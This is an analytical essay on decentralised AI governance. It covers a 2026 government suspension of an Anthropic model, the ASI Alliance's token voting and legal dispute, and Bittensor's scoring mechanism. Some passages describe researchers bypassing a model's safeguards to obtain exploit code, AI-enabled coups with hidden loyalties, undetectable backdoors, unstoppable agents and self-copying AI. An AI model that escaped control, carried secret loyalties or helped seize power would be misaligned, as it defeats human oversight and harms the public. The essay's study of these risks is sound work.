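# Decentralised AI as an answer to concentrated power: blockchain and multi-stakeholder governance, and their limits

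## What concentrated control of AI means, and what can be decentralised

Decentralised AI is a loose term for AI in which many independent parties share the computing, training, ownership or rules. Some supporters come from cryptocurrency and want to run AI through blockchains, which are records that many computers keep together. Others work in universities, public policy or AI companies, and want companies, governments and members of the public to make decisions jointly, which is known as multi-stakeholder governance. Both groups worry about concentration of power, where very few people can decide how advanced AI is built and used and no one can check them. Enthusiasts for decentralisation often overlook the separate question of whether sharing control also makes an AI system behave as intended.

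### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government invoked export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It described this as recalling a product that had reached hundreds of millions of people.

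The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then tested eight other models, most of them its own older ones, and all could produce the same demonstration. This is Anthropic's own account of a dispute it was involved in, but it named the models, so outsiders can repeat the test. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. Anthropic meanwhile promised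 officials earlier access to future models and a share of its computing power for their tests.

Critics objected mostly to the procedure. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision entirely arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing and no agreed threshold for danger. Anthropic itself accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in statute. In August, however, the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models (the most capable at a given time) and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, considers it voluntary in name only. Two months later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered and who was allowed to read it.

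This case is a strong example for advocates of decentralised AI. One letter to one company took a model away from all its users in an evening, and they had no say in the decision and no copy to fall back on. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by academic and industry researchers, describes the problem that decentralisation addresses in similar terms: a small set of entities can dictate who gets to use a system and how it evolves. Some advocates have a financial interest in this argument, though it may still be right. Grayscale's *Bittensor on the Eve of the First Halving* describes a growing need for decentralised alternatives, and also reports that Grayscale, an asset manager, has filed papers for a trust that would give investors exposure to the token of one such network.

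But the episode also supports an opposite lesson. The order worked because there was a company to send it to. If Fable had been as dangerous as officials feared, almost anyone would have wanted it withdrawn quickly and completely, and a model without an operator would have stayed available. Moving the decision from Anthropic to Washington changed who could use Fable, but changing how it handled a request took engineers and a new classifier.

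### How few people could end up in control

Writers on power concentration are concerned with something much more serious than an outage of less than three weeks. Power today is unequal but still fairly widely spread. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that over two billion people live in electoral democracies, that no country earns more than a quarter of world output, and that no company earns as much as 1%. Power is spread this way partly because rulers and owners need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall and workers can strike. If AI systems do these jobs instead, people lose that leverage.

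Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that if AI can find flaws in any important software, or guide drones that hunt people down, then only AI can defend against it, and every army will come to depend on an AI supplier. The leading companies are currently within a few months of one another. But Cotra worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems and a small lead can become decisive.

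*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, identifies three ways AI could enable a seizure of power. Leaders could staff an army or a civil service with AI loyal to them personally. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI capabilities for themselves.

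*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026 under the name nonplus, gives odds of roughly 23% that control of the future will fall to a group of fewer than 25 people. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental work, arrives this century, and that whoever controls an AI system can count on it to carry out their wishes. The figure is a rough judgement with wide ranges, and the essay acknowledges that it comes from gut estimates mixed with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates.

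The breakdown is more useful than the total because it comes with reasons that readers can dispute. Heads of government account for more than half of the risk. The two routes that contribute most are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company. Routes through company leaders come to only about 8%, mainly because a company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it, of which the June order was a mild example.

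This is a problem for much of decentralised AI, which presents itself as the alternative to big technology companies. If nonplus is roughly right, a scheme that takes a model away from a chief executive but leaves it within easy reach of a president has dealt with the smaller part of the problem. A network with machines in thirty countries is harder for a president to control, because no single government can give orders to all of it. How much that protects anyone depends on what the network contains. If the strongest models are still in a few data centres, a head of government can seize those instead.

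### Blockchains, tokens and votes

Many of the proposals rely on the technology behind cryptocurrency. In a made-up example, ten translators share a translation model and a common fund, with no treasurer. Each keeps a copy of the same list of payments, and their computers must agree on every new line before adding it. If Ben edits his copy to make himself richer, the other nine computers ignore it because it no longer matches theirs. The list is a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers and designed so that no single one can rewrite it.

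The units on the list are tokens, which the members can trade and use for payment. Ana holds 550 of the 1,000 tokens, and the other nine members hold 50 each. Ana would like to earn more by scoring the quality of her colleagues' work, and to do so she must lock up 100 tokens as a deposit. Locking up tokens to gain rewards, voting weight or a role in the network is called staking. Ana's stake makes her a validator, a participant who checks or scores what others do. If she is found to have scored dishonestly, she loses part of the deposit, a penalty called slashing.

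The club's rules are a program on the blockchain. If a member proposes spending 60 tokens on a dictionary and the holders of more than half the tokens vote yes, the program makes the payment without anyone's signature. A body whose rules and votes run this way is a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO.

Ana, with 550 tokens, wins every vote alone. Allen and colleagues call token-weighted voting "inherently plutocratic" for this reason, and describe several repairs. Under quadratic voting, for instance, a member's votes equal the square root of the tokens held. Ana would then have about 23.5 votes against 63.6 for the other nine together, and would need allies. The repair has a hole in it, though. If Ana divides the 550 tokens among eight invented members, those eight accounts have about 66.3 votes between them and Ana is back in charge. A permissionless network, one open to anyone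 who meets the technical requirements, has no dependable way to tell eight people from one person with eight accounts. (A whitelisted network, which admits only approved participants, can check, but then somebody has to do the approving.)

Real DAOs are less automatic than the name suggests. Many keep their money in accounts that a few trusted people must sign for, and many have a security council, a small group that can overturn a vote if it suspects fraud. There may be good reasons for these arrangements, but they mean that formal control (who decides under the written rules) can differ from actual control (who can change or stop the system).

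The gap is even wider for AI. Suppose the translators vote that their model should stop translating personal insults. Paying for a dictionary was easy because the money exists only as lines on the shared list, but the model has to run somewhere else. On a typical blockchain every validator repeats every calculation, which is practical for payments and votes but not for a large AI model. So the model runs on an ordinary server, say Carl's, and the vote has an effect only if Carl acts on it. Allen and colleagues discuss one remedy, which is to make a developer like Carl stake tokens and forfeit them unless he can prove that he trained the model as the members decided. They judge that the methods for proving this are far behind what the largest models would require.

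### The layers of an AI system

Carl's server is one of several layers of an AI system, and one party or many could hold each layer. The bottom layer is the chips. Ownership of chips can spread quite easily, and people already rent out their own processors through networks, but very few companies still make the chips.

Training, the next layer above chips, turns data and computing power into a working model. The machines doing it have to exchange enormous amounts of data. Their connections are very fast inside a data centre, but slower and less reliable across the public internet. Allen and colleagues think that scattered networks probably save money on small jobs, but that poor connections could cancel the saving on very large ones. They add that nobody yet has systematic figures comparing the two approaches.

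Training an AI model produces its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Whoever has all of them can run and alter the model. A developer who puts the weights online for anyone to download has made an open-weight model. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are public, so the release cannot be undone. An order like the one of June 2026 would have had little effect if Fable's weights had been on thousands of private machines.

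Running a trained model across many people's machines is much easier than training one that way, but the owner of a borrowed machine might read the data that passes through it. Some processors now have a sealed area that the machine's operator cannot read with software. Using it slows a model with 8 billion weights by under 7% and one with 70 billion hardly at all, according to figures cited by Allen and colleagues. The sealed area gives much weaker protection against someone who can physically tamper with the hardware, which matters when the hardware is in a stranger's house.

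The last layer is the rules about what the model should refuse to do, whose values it should reflect and how safe it must be before release. The obstacle to decentralising this layer is less technical. Allen and colleagues see little point in a public vote on a model's internal architecture, but they think questions of value suit wide participation well. They place safety testing somewhere in between because it mixes judgement with expertise. AI companies have run experiments in public input, but they have had little commercial reason to let the public decide.

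*Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen (Decentralization Research Center, October 2026), is the broadest recent survey of what remains concentrated in AI and what has been decentralised. It draws on 36 interviews and nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. It finds that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, and that working systems exist everywhere else. The survey is sympathetic to the alternatives, since its interviewees build or study them and builders wrote its three case studies. A system can also count as working without many people using it or depending on it.

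Vance-Law and Bligen also say that the alternatives do not need to match frontier systems, and that most of them lie outside the safety debate about those few systems. A hospital that wants to stop depending on a single vendor may need only a decent model under its own control. This is much less reassuring to someone worried about fewer than 25 people controlling the future, because the two layers that remain concentrated are the ones that produce the most powerful systems.

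*A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, written at the MIT Media Lab by Singh, Lu and colleagues, divides the subject differently, into decentralising data, computation and coordination. It starts with data because so much of it is held by institutions such as hospitals that cannot simply hand it over. Singh, Lu and colleagues support decentralisation but consider blockchains insufficient by themselves, partly because blockchain projects have mostly been about money. They also describe a conflict between privacy and accountability, which supporters tend to want together. Privacy protects honest participants, but it also lets a malicious one corrupt a shared model without being identified.

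Decentralising one layer of an AI system does not decentralise the others. A company can publish a model's weights and still be the only one that can afford to train its successor. Token holders can vote on the rules for a model that runs on one firm's servers. Calling an AI project decentralised is therefore ambiguous unless the description specifies which part.

### Control and alignment

Even a full answer to that leaves much open. Any arrangement for sharing control raises three questions: who decides, who can stop the system, and whether the system follows the decisions. A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others, as the translators show. Ana decides, because of those 550 tokens, but Carl can stop the model by pulling out a plug. And even if Carl faithfully retrains it to leave out insults, it may still translate some of them, because training is an imprecise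 way to control a model's behaviour.

That last problem is alignment. An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims its developers or governors intend. Politicians also use the word in a different sense, which causes confusion. Fortune (2026) reported that when access to Fable returned, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote of having worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Lutnick was talking about whose aims the model should serve, which is a separate question from whether it reliably serves anyone's aims. Allen and colleagues use the word more broadly still, for models that fit the values of society. Under that definition, a public vote can contribute to alignment by establishing what those values are, but it cannot get them into the model.

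When Davidson and colleagues introduced their work on coups on the forum LessWrong, they compared two scenarios. In one, superhuman AI is misaligned and seizes power for itself. In the other, a small group controls superhuman AI, which seizes power for the group. The scenarios are similar but call for different remedies. The second goes most smoothly if alignment works, since a would-be dictator needs AI that follows orders. It lacks legitimate control, in which the right people decide by a procedure that others have reason to accept. Sharing control addresses this second scenario, but it helps against misaligned AI only if the people who share control can notice that something is wrong and act in time.

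Acting in time usually means stopping the system, which decentralisation can make harder. Engineers prize blockchains for censorship resistance, which means that nobody can block a valid transaction or shut the record down. A government could not stop an AI system with the same property, whether its order was arbitrary or justified. Most AI agents that use cryptocurrency today are far from having this property. They can pay their own bills, but Allen and colleagues point out that an operator can still turn off the servers they run on. The same survey lists unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining AI and blockchains, and a similar worry arises in the debate over whether advanced models are safer in many hands or few.

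To check that a system does what people decided, blockchain enthusiasts often propose recording the training data, the model's identity, and every question and reply. Allen and colleagues explain why these records are not enough. A record stating which data went into a model does not prove that the data was used. Even knowing the data for certain would not be enough to determine how the model behaves, because the training procedure and the machines it ran on also matter. Repeating the training to check the result generally fails too, since most training involves chance and will not produce the same weights twice. Even someone with the complete weights has no generally effective way to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour deliberately trained into the model. A model could therefore have a secret loyalty of the kind that Davidson and colleagues fear, even if all its rules had passed a fair vote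 and the votes were on permanent public record.

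## The ASI Alliance: token holders as governors of a planned superintelligence

In March 2024 three cryptocurrency projects announced that they would merge their tokens and build "decentralized" superintelligence together as the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, or ASI Alliance. SingularityNET runs a marketplace where developers sell AI services. Fetch.ai has a blockchain for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks and make payments for their owners. Ocean Protocol helps people share and sell data. According to *Fetch.ai, Singularitynet and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024), the announcement on Fetch.ai's website, the three tokens were together worth $7.5 billion, and the benefits of superintelligence are too great for a few people to control.

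The Alliance still has no superintelligence, so nobody can yet observe token holders governing one. But the founders' written reasons and rules, the token holders' votes, and the partners' 2025 dispute over about 286 million tokens give a fair idea of what the voters control.

### Goertzel's case for participation

The Alliance's chief executive is Ben Goertzel, who founded SingularityNET and has worked for over thirty years on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human thought. In *The crusade against the oligopolies*, an essay for the newspaper City AM, he explains how he, an AI researcher, came to work in blockchain. He starts with a game that Per Molander analyses in *The Anatomy of Inequality*. Players bet against one another repeatedly, and those who can afford more losses win more on average.

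Suppose a bet costs $100 and pays back $250 half the time, for an average gain of $25. Someone with $10,000 should take it whenever it comes up, but someone with exactly $100 may sensibly refuse, because they have an even chance of going broke in the first round. The richer player keeps gaining $25 a round on average, so the gap grows even though nobody cheats. Goertzel sees this process in AI, where a few advertising companies dominate research and hire a disturbing proportion of AI PhDs. He also sees it in cryptocurrency, where a few coins that he considers technically inferior have captured most of the market's value.

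Goertzel instead wants AGI to be controlled by "a vast network of people in a democratic and intensely participatory way". He calls this by far the best bet for AGI that develops mostly in cooperation with humanity "as our values and culture advance".

That last phrase makes the argument stronger than a complaint about big technology companies. People's values will keep changing, so nobody can write down today what an AGI should aim for in fifty years. An AGI with a single owner would serve that owner's aims, and everyone else could only hope that the owner's views improved. If a great many people kept steering the AGI, its aims could change with their values. On this reading, participation lets people keep correcting the system for as long as it exists.

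Goertzel also does not expect votes alone to produce ethical machines. He is building Hyperon, an AGI design that combines neural networks, logical reasoning and evolutionary learning, although he reports spending even more time on SingularityNET.

Government ownership is the obvious alternative to governance by token holders. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, shares the concern about who will own and control a future with AI, and would give the public a large share of that ownership. Goertzel replied to Sanders in June 2026, but he had already given a reason to prefer a network to a government shareholder in the City AM essay. He accepts that a decentralised system may have strong centres, provided that none is locked in and unable to adapt. A state that owned half of every large AI company would be very hard to dislodge. State ownership would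 also put more of AI within reach of heads of government, whom nonplus estimates to be the largest source of risk.

Sanders has a good counterargument, since citizens get a vote without having to buy anything. Goertzel's "vast network of people" was also much smaller than the phrase suggests. At the merger, Fetch.ai announced that about 225,000 wallets held one of the three tokens, and that several hundred thousand people kept their tokens on exchanges.

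### The rules on paper

The founders gave themselves the top positions. Humayun Sheikh of Fetch.ai became chairman of a governing council, and Goertzel became its chief executive. Ocean's co-founders, Trent McConaghy and Bruce Pon, took the other two seats. Each of the three projects had its own foundation, which kept its own staff, leaders and treasury and could leave the alliance.

The law firm Mayer Brown compared this arrangement with a corporate joint venture. Its *Three-Body Problem* (2024) describes the proposed rules, under which the Alliance needed approval from two thirds of the council and, separately, a majority vote of token holders to admit a new project, issue more tokens or change the council's constitution. All three foundations then had to ratify the decision before it became binding. The council could choose to put other significant matters to a vote.

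If each council member had one vote, a two-thirds majority required three of the four votes. Pon and McConaghy together could therefore block any of these decisions, although holders of Ocean's token were due only about 23% of the merged supply. Holders of Fetch.ai's token kept about 44% but had one founder on the council.

Mayer Brown found that each foundation was supposed to ratify decisions by its own procedure, but nobody had explained who would take part once the separate tokens no longer existed. It also found that the council and the foundations owed token holders no fiduciary duty, the legal duty that requires company directors to put the company's interests before their own. A token holder who disliked the council's actions had much less protection than a shareholder would.

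The rules guaranteed token holders a say over membership, money and the constitution, which is roughly what shareholders get. None of the compulsory votes that Mayer Brown lists concerns the training, testing or release of an AI system, though the council could in principle have asked token holders about these too.

The three projects joined the Alliance by different methods. Fetch.ai held three votes, SingularityNET held one that required a supermajority, and Ocean joined without asking its token holders.

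### One vote in numbers

The second of Fetch.ai's three votes, called ASI-02, asked holders of its token, FET, to start merging SingularityNET's token, AGIX, into the new token. Voting opened on 8 April 2024 and lasted five days. According to Valopers' *ASI-02* (2024), holders cast 240,798,390 FET (99.55%) in favour and 1,076,131 against, with another 12,687 split between abstention and a separate veto option. Turnout was 43.79%, just above the 40% quorum (the minimum turnout for a valid result).

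Votes totalled 241.9 million FET. If that was 43.79% of the eligible tokens, about 552 million tokens could vote (241.9 million divided by 0.4379). Calculating their share of all FET requires the supply before the merger. Fetch.ai's announcement gave a merged supply of 2.631 billion. Subtracting the 1.478 billion new tokens that the Alliance planned to create for AGIX and OCEAN holders leaves about 1.153 billion FET from before the merger.

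| | FET (millions) | Share of all FET |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens before the merger | 1,153 | 100% |
| Eligible to vote | 552.4 | 47.9% |
| Needed for the quorum | 221.0 | 19.2% |
| Votes cast | 241.9 | 21.0% |
| In favour | 240.8 | 20.9% |
| Against | 1.1 | 0.1% |

So the 99.55% majority represented about a fifth of the tokens, and 9% of the larger supply that the merger would create.

Most FET, about 600 million, did not count in the vote because they were not staked. The ASI Alliance's *Governance* page describes voting as open to all FET holders, and holders could have staked their tokens to take part. People who kept tokens on an exchange were usually in a worse position because the exchange held the tokens for them. AGIX holders had their own vote at SingularityNET, but OCEAN holders had none. Neither did people who used the projects' AI services without owning tokens, or the rest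 of humanity, on whose behalf the Alliance meant to build superintelligence.

The opponents had no chance of winning this vote, but they might have done better by persuading supporters not to take part. The total passed the quorum by only 21 million FET, less than 2% of all tokens, so a few large holders could have defeated the proposal by not voting. The totals don't show whether the 240.8 million votes in favour came from fifty thousand small holders or a handful of very rich ones.

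Research on other DAOs gives some reason to suspect the second. In their review *Slaying the Dragon*, Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) name concentrated holdings, low participation and a drift back to central control as persistent problems. They are fairly sympathetic to DAOs, which they think can make decisions more open and involve more people in them. But a few people own a large share of most cryptocurrencies, and usually the votes that go with it. Many DAOs also vote on an ordinary website to avoid transaction fees, which lets the people in charge ignore the result. Allen and colleagues add that people can buy votes outright, and that holders who delegate their votes tend to choose people who are already prominent and wealthy. Bittensor, a blockchain market that pays for machine intelligence, has a similar problem with concentrated stake.

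Molander's game makes this a bigger problem for Goertzel than for most supporters of DAOs. If small advantages compound whenever people bet against one another, they should compound among token holders as well. Large holders can stake more, earn more rewards and gain more votes, which they can use to set the rewards. Goertzel's answer in the essay is that people should cooperate in making new kinds of money, where big technology companies have no head start. But anyone with dollars can buy FET, so people and companies that are already rich can buy a head start. A voting system that ignored wealth would avoid this, and some people in cryptocurrency have looked for one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, has suggested markets and human juries as alternatives to token votes, but the Alliance kept token-weighted voting.

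### The break-up

On 9 October 2025 Ocean Protocol Foundation withdrew its directors and resigned from the Alliance with immediate effect. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reports that Ocean wanted its own funding and control over its token. It planned to use some of its profits to buy and destroy OCEAN tokens, which would make the remaining ones scarcer. The Alliance responded: "Alignment is vital in any evolving partnership. Transitions are natural."

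The transition soon led to a lawsuit over a large reserve of OCEAN. The ASI Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, an open note from Ocean's former partners, traces the reserve to May 2023, when Ocean created 719.1 million OCEAN, 51% of the total supply, in an account that needed several people's signatures. Ocean described these tokens as community incentives. In 2024, all three founding projects agreed in a joint paper on the merger that about 700 million OCEAN would still go to such incentives.

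In June 2025 oceanDAO, the body in charge of the reserve, moved its assets to Ocean Expeditions, a new entity in the Cayman Islands. Bruce Pon was its only director and one of several people with keys to its wallets. On 1 July Ocean Expeditions converted 661 million OCEAN into FET. CryptoSlate's *Crypto's flagship AI project fractures* reports that it received 286,456,967 FET, which matches the merger's fixed rate of 0.433226 FET per OCEAN. The lawsuit alleges that Ocean then sold about 263 million of these, more than a tenth of all FET in circulation, and that this lowered the price for other holders.

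The conversion gave the keyholders 286 million FET, more than the 241.9 million that all sides together cast in the ASI-02 vote. If they had staked it in a ballot with that turnout, they could have decided the result alone. According to The Block, Ocean said when it left that holders had converted 81% of all OCEAN into FET. That is roughly 1.14 billion of a total supply of about 1.41 billion OCEAN. Well over half of it came from the one reserve, which makes the 81% figure weaker evidence of broad support for the merger.

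Fetch.ai and three token holders filed the lawsuit in a federal court in Manhattan on 4 November 2025 as a class action, seeking to represent everyone in the same position. They accuse Ocean and its founders of fraud and breach of contract, among other things. Their main claim is that Ocean presented oceanDAO as autonomous while a small group could move its assets without token holders' approval.

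Ocean denies wrongdoing. Its lawyer, Preston Byrne, told CryptoSlate that the suit seemed designed for social media and was unlikely to succeed in court. Ocean Protocol Foundation says it did not control oceanDAO. It also argued that the Alliance had no claim to oceanDAO's tokens because oceanDAO had never been a party to the merger agreement, according to a statement of 27 October 2025 in the case file kept by Bubblemaps, a firm that traces blockchain payments. BeInCrypto reports Sheikh's accusation that Ocean sold over $100 million of community tokens, whereas Ocean puts the amount raised at about $22.4 million and says it was for the Ocean community.

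In its open note, the Alliance asks where token holders voted to approve the conversion and the sales, and who chose the keyholders. The Alliance is not neutral, and its question doesn't show that no vote took place. But Ocean's point about the merger agreement doesn't answer the question. Even if the tokens never belonged to the Alliance, OCEAN holders might still have been entitled to vote on what happened to them.

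Most recently, in February 2026, Ocean's co-founders and an associated organisation asked the court to dismiss the case. Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* (2025), a page that tracks the case before Judge Dale Ho, summarises their argument that a New York court has no jurisdiction over defendants who live in Romania and Germany, or over the decentralised organisation itself. This has no bearing on whether the allegations are true, but it shows a drawback of decentralisation that its supporters seldom mention. If a government cannot easily give an organisation orders, the organisation's own members may also struggle to sue it.

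Goertzel told CryptoSlate that some of Ocean's actions had been a very unpleasant surprise, and that the Alliance was continuing towards decentralised AGI without Ocean. For his argument, the behaviour of Ocean's founders matters less than how easily it could happen. FET holders had voted on whether to merge, but the largest movement of tokens to come out of the merger needed only the signatures of a few keyholders.

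### From a vote to a model's behaviour

Better rules might fix much of this. The Alliance could require a vote before anyone moves a large reserve, cap the votes of large holders, and make the council legally answerable to its members. Even with these rules, it would be unclear what would make an AGI built by the Alliance obey the token holders. They might vote, on a high turnout, that the AGI must never help anyone rig an election, but the AGI would still need some reason or mechanism to comply.

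*AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) reviewed ten AI tokens, including those of the Alliance's founding projects, and found that only Cortex was designed to run its AI on the blockchain itself. The others use ordinary computers for all or most of the work. On SingularityNET, developers run AI services on their own servers, and customers use the blockchain to find services, pay for them and track their reputations. Customers have to trust that a server is running the model they paid for. SingularityNET holds payments in escrow, so a developer who delivers nothing may go unpaid, but a plausible wrong answer is harder to catch.

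Mafrur calls the underlying difficulty the verification dilemma. For many AI tasks, the only sure way to check an answer is to repeat the computation, which leaves little reason to pay a stranger to do it. One proposal is to pay only when several providers give the same answer. This costs more and works best for simple tasks such as labelling pictures. It would also do little to enforce the election rule, because if every provider ran the same AGI with the same flaw, their answers would match even though they all broke the rule.

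Engineers also have to train the model to follow the vote. Most alignment methods rely on human feedback during training, and Allen and colleagues observe that the values in this feedback are often implicit, which makes them hard to control or even to state clearly. An engineer would have to turn "never help anyone to rig an election" into training examples, and decide whether the rule covers advice on drawing constituency boundaries or a lawful but misleading leaflet. The engineer would settle hundreds of such cases, and few token holders would look at them. Allen and colleagues expect most people to find these decisions too technical to take part in, which would leave the power with a minority of experts. Even after this training, the AGI might still break the rule, just as the translators' model might still translate some insults.

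Very few people have tried to govern a model this way. Allen and colleagues conclude that community governance of alignment "has been explored but not put into practice". One experiment they describe, Inclusive.AI, used DAO-style voting with groups who usually have little influence over AI, and studied how different ways of distributing tokens affected the results and people's sense of fairness. Across such experiments, researchers found that public opinion shifted often, the selection of participants was biased, and views on polarising issues were hard to combine. Modulus Labs and Giza, two blockchain projects exploring DAOs for AI networks, let members govern the network's technical settings but not the models. Allen and colleagues note that decentralisation has so far mostly helped AI agents pay one another, and does not by itself improve their training or safeguards.

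This leaves a gap in Goertzel's inference. Participatory control leads to cooperative AGI only if the people in control can make the AGI do what they decide. If training can do that reliably, it matters a great deal whether a few people or millions choose the aims, but otherwise neither a fair vote nor a dictator's order would reliably control the AGI.

There is also a smaller gap between the interests of token holders and those of humanity. The token's price depends on the Alliance's success, so if engineers asked for another year of safety testing before a profitable release, many holders would lose money by agreeing. Some would agree anyway, but people with no tokens could consider the request without that financial stake.

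Goertzel could accept most of this. In the City AM essay he writes that decentralisation is "not intrinsically a good thing" and can work better or worse than centralisation, and he admits that elegant token models rarely work out as planned. He could then point out that the gap between decision and behaviour is just as wide at a private company, because a chief executive's instruction doesn't enter a model's weights any more reliably than a vote does. In either case somebody has to solve the technical problem, which is why he works on Hyperon, and somebody has to choose the aims. Participation would improve that choice, and many more people would be watching for mistakes and have the standing to demand repairs.

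He could borrow another idea from Allen and colleagues, who suggest that different communities could govern their own versions of a model, so humanity would not have to settle its values in a single vote. That seems attractive for questions of taste, religion or politics, but much less so for the election rule, because anyone who wanted to rig an election would use the most permissive version.

The reply about companies shows that voting on an AI's aims need not be pointless, but it reduces the claim to saying that participation is the best way to choose what an AGI should do. The cooperation would depend on a separate technical success.

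The promised continual repair might also be too slow in an emergency. Anthropic switched off Fable within hours of the June 2026 order. The Alliance took five days to hold a near-unanimous vote, and under its paper rules a change to the constitution would also have needed approval from the council and three foundations. That delay would be acceptable if an AGI were giving slightly biased career advice, but not if it were copying itself onto other people's computers. The Alliance could let a few people act at once, as many DAOs do with their security councils, but those people would then actually control the AGI when control mattered most.

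## Bittensor: a blockchain market that pays for machine intelligence

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people to produce AI work and judge it. Jacob Steeves and Ala Shaabana founded it in 2019, and its currency, TAO, is the most valuable of the AI tokens. The ASI Alliance asks token holders to vote on proposals, whereas Bittensor relies mainly on a market. Anyone who meets the technical requirements can compete to do the work, and the work with the best scores should earn the most. People don't have to agree in advance on what AI ought to do. Bittensor has been making these payments for years, so its public records give a good idea of who earns the money and who controls the scoring.

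### How the work is divided

Bittensor has 128 subnets, which are separate markets for particular kinds of AI work, such as generating images or predicting how proteins fold. Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, puts the new TAO going to them at about $1.2 million a day in March 2026. (Maymin co-owns a project on the network.)

Each subnet has an owner, who writes its rules. The owner of a hypothetical translation subnet might require translations within ten seconds and tests on passages that already have a good translation. Miners produce the translations by running AI models on their own computers. Validators send them passages and score the results, and each validator's scores count in proportion to the tokens staked behind that validator. People who don't want to score anything can become delegators by adding their tokens to a validator's stake in return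 for a share of the earnings.

About every 72 minutes, each subnet shares out newly created tokens. Learn Bittensor, the network's user guide, gives the split as 41% to miners, 41% to validators and their delegators, and 18% to the subnet's owner. If a validator earns 100 tokens and charges a 10% commission, the remaining 90 go to the people whose tokens make up its stake, so a delegator who supplied a fifth of the stake receives 18.

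### Yuma Consensus step by step

A network that rents out storage can use cryptography to check that a computer still holds a file. The quality of a translation is harder to check, because validators can honestly disagree about which translation is better. A group of validators could give their own miners high scores and claim to prefer their work. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* describes the procedure the network uses to limit this.

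Suppose the translation subnet has two miners, Gus and Hana, and three validators, Dina, Emil and Farah. Each validator divides a total score of 1 between the miners. Dina gives Gus 0.9, Emil gives him 0.4 and Farah gives him 0.3, so Hana's scores are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7. Dina has 45% of the stake, Emil has 30% and Farah has 25%.

The procedure first finds a ceiling for each miner, known as the stake-weighted median. This is the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake matched or exceeded. Only Dina gave Gus 0.9, and she has just 45% of the stake. Dina and Emil, who together have 75%, both gave him at least 0.4, so his ceiling is 0.4.

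The next step, clipping, lowers any score above the ceiling to the ceiling. Dina's 0.9 becomes 0.4, and the other two scores stay as they are. The procedure then weights each score by stake and adds them up:

(0.45 × 0.4) + (0.30 × 0.4) + (0.25 × 0.3) = 0.375

Without clipping, Gus would have had 0.6. Hana's ceiling is 0.6, and her result is also 0.375. Miners earn in proportion to their results, so Gus and Hana each get half of the miners' tokens.

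Now suppose that Dina has 55% of the stake, Emil 25% and Farah 20%, and that nobody changes a score. Dina has a majority alone, so Gus's ceiling rises to 0.9 and his highest score stands:

(0.55 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.4) + (0.20 × 0.3) = 0.655

Dina's score of 0.1 for Hana also becomes Hana's ceiling, which cuts Emil's and Farah's scores for Hana to 0.1. Hana's result falls to 0.1, and Gus receives 87% of the miners' tokens.

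Validators earn through bonds, claims on a share of validators' pay linked to a particular miner's success. A validator's bond with a miner grows with the validator's stake and the score it gives the miner, but a penalty reduces the bond if that score is above the ceiling. The network averages bonds over time, typically giving the newest figure 10% of the weight, so a validator who spots a good miner early keeps an advantage for a while. The last row of the table assumes the maximum penalty and scores that stay the same long enough for the average to settle.

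| | Dina has 45% of stake | Dina has 55% of stake |
|---|---|---|
| Gus's ceiling | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Gus's result | 0.375 | 0.655 |
| Hana's ceiling | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Hana's result | 0.375 | 0.1 |
| Gus's share of miners' pay | 50% | 87% |
| Dina's share of validators' pay | 30% | 73% |

Gus's translations are equally good in both columns, but Bittensor counts work as good only if validators holding a majority of stake score it highly. Clipping at 45% uses the same arithmetic whether Dina is Gus's sister or the only validator who reads Portuguese well, so it can prevent a fraud but can also suppress the only informed opinion.

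Bittensor says that the procedure resists manipulation only when the majority of stake is honest. Its simulations show that even an honest majority may not be enough. When honest validators hold 60% of the stake and all agree, honest miners must supply 60% of the subnet's real value for their side to keep its share. If the honest validators' scores typically vary by 40% of the average, honest miners must supply 73%, because cheating is easier to hide among honest disagreements.

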